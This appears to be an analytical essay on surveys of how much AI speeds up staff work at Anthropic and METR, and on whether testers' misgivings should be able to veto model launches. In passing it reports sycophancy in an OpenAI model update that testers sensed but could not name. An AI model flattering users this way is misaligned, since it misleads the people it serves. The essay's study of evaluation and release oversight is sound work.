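Surveys are more useful when their wording stays the same. Anthropic has published or collected several estimates of how much AI helps its staff, including an average gain of 50% in its study of how employees work. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes a median of 2 times and an average above 3 times for heavy users from the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, and suspects that both are inflated.

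| Who answered | Reported gain in productivity or speed |
|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers in the staff study | 1.5 times |
| Heavy users, Claude Opus 4.5 system card | 2 times (median) |
| 130 employees, Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Staff voting in Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times (average) |

The apparent eightfold rise in gains is based on different groups' answers to different questions. Some of the growth is probably real, but these figures don't show how much.

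METR surveyed 349 technical workers, using the same wording for three dates. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The consistent wording makes the answers easier to interpret, but the workers gave all three at once, so the 2025 figure depends on memory. Asking the same people the same question every March would be better. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial in which developers misjudged their speed, or AI may have helped less with their work.

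In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a field for entering any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report how long each participant had used the model. An employee who has used it for an afternoon knows much less about its limits than one who has used it for a month.

### A veto, or a reason to run more tests

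People who want to give developers' judgment a formal role can point to OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns. They argue that some faults will always appear before anyone has written a test for them, and that testers' objections are easy to ignore if they have no formal power and everything else looks good. Others would use developers' judgment only to decide what to measure. They argue that a tester who thinks a model is off should help write a test, and that its result should decide the launch.

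Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how often testers raise false alarms. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates a year, two of them bad, and testers object to both bad updates and six good ones. A veto would block all eight, including six that users would have been glad to have. If each objection instead led to three days of extra testing, the company would spend 24 days on the tests and release the six good updates. It would still stop the two bad ones if the tests found what was wrong with them.

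The tests might not find the problem. OpenAI's testers couldn't say what was bothering them, and a team investigating tone and style might have missed the sycophancy. That favours a temporary veto on release while more people use the model, until they can either describe the problem or agree that there isn't one.

Giving developers the power to stop a launch could also make their testimony less honest, because colleagues who have spent months on the launch may put pressure on them. Anthropic's decision to question only the staff who gave worrying answers shows how such pressure can arise without anyone intending it. Secret ballots would help, but managers would then be unable to ask objectors what they saw.

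Neither side knows how often testers' objections turn out to be wrong. OpenAI described its testers' misgivings because they turned out to be right, and there is no public record of the launches that testers disliked and users didn't. A company could start such a record with its next update by writing down every objection before launch and checking three months later which were justified.
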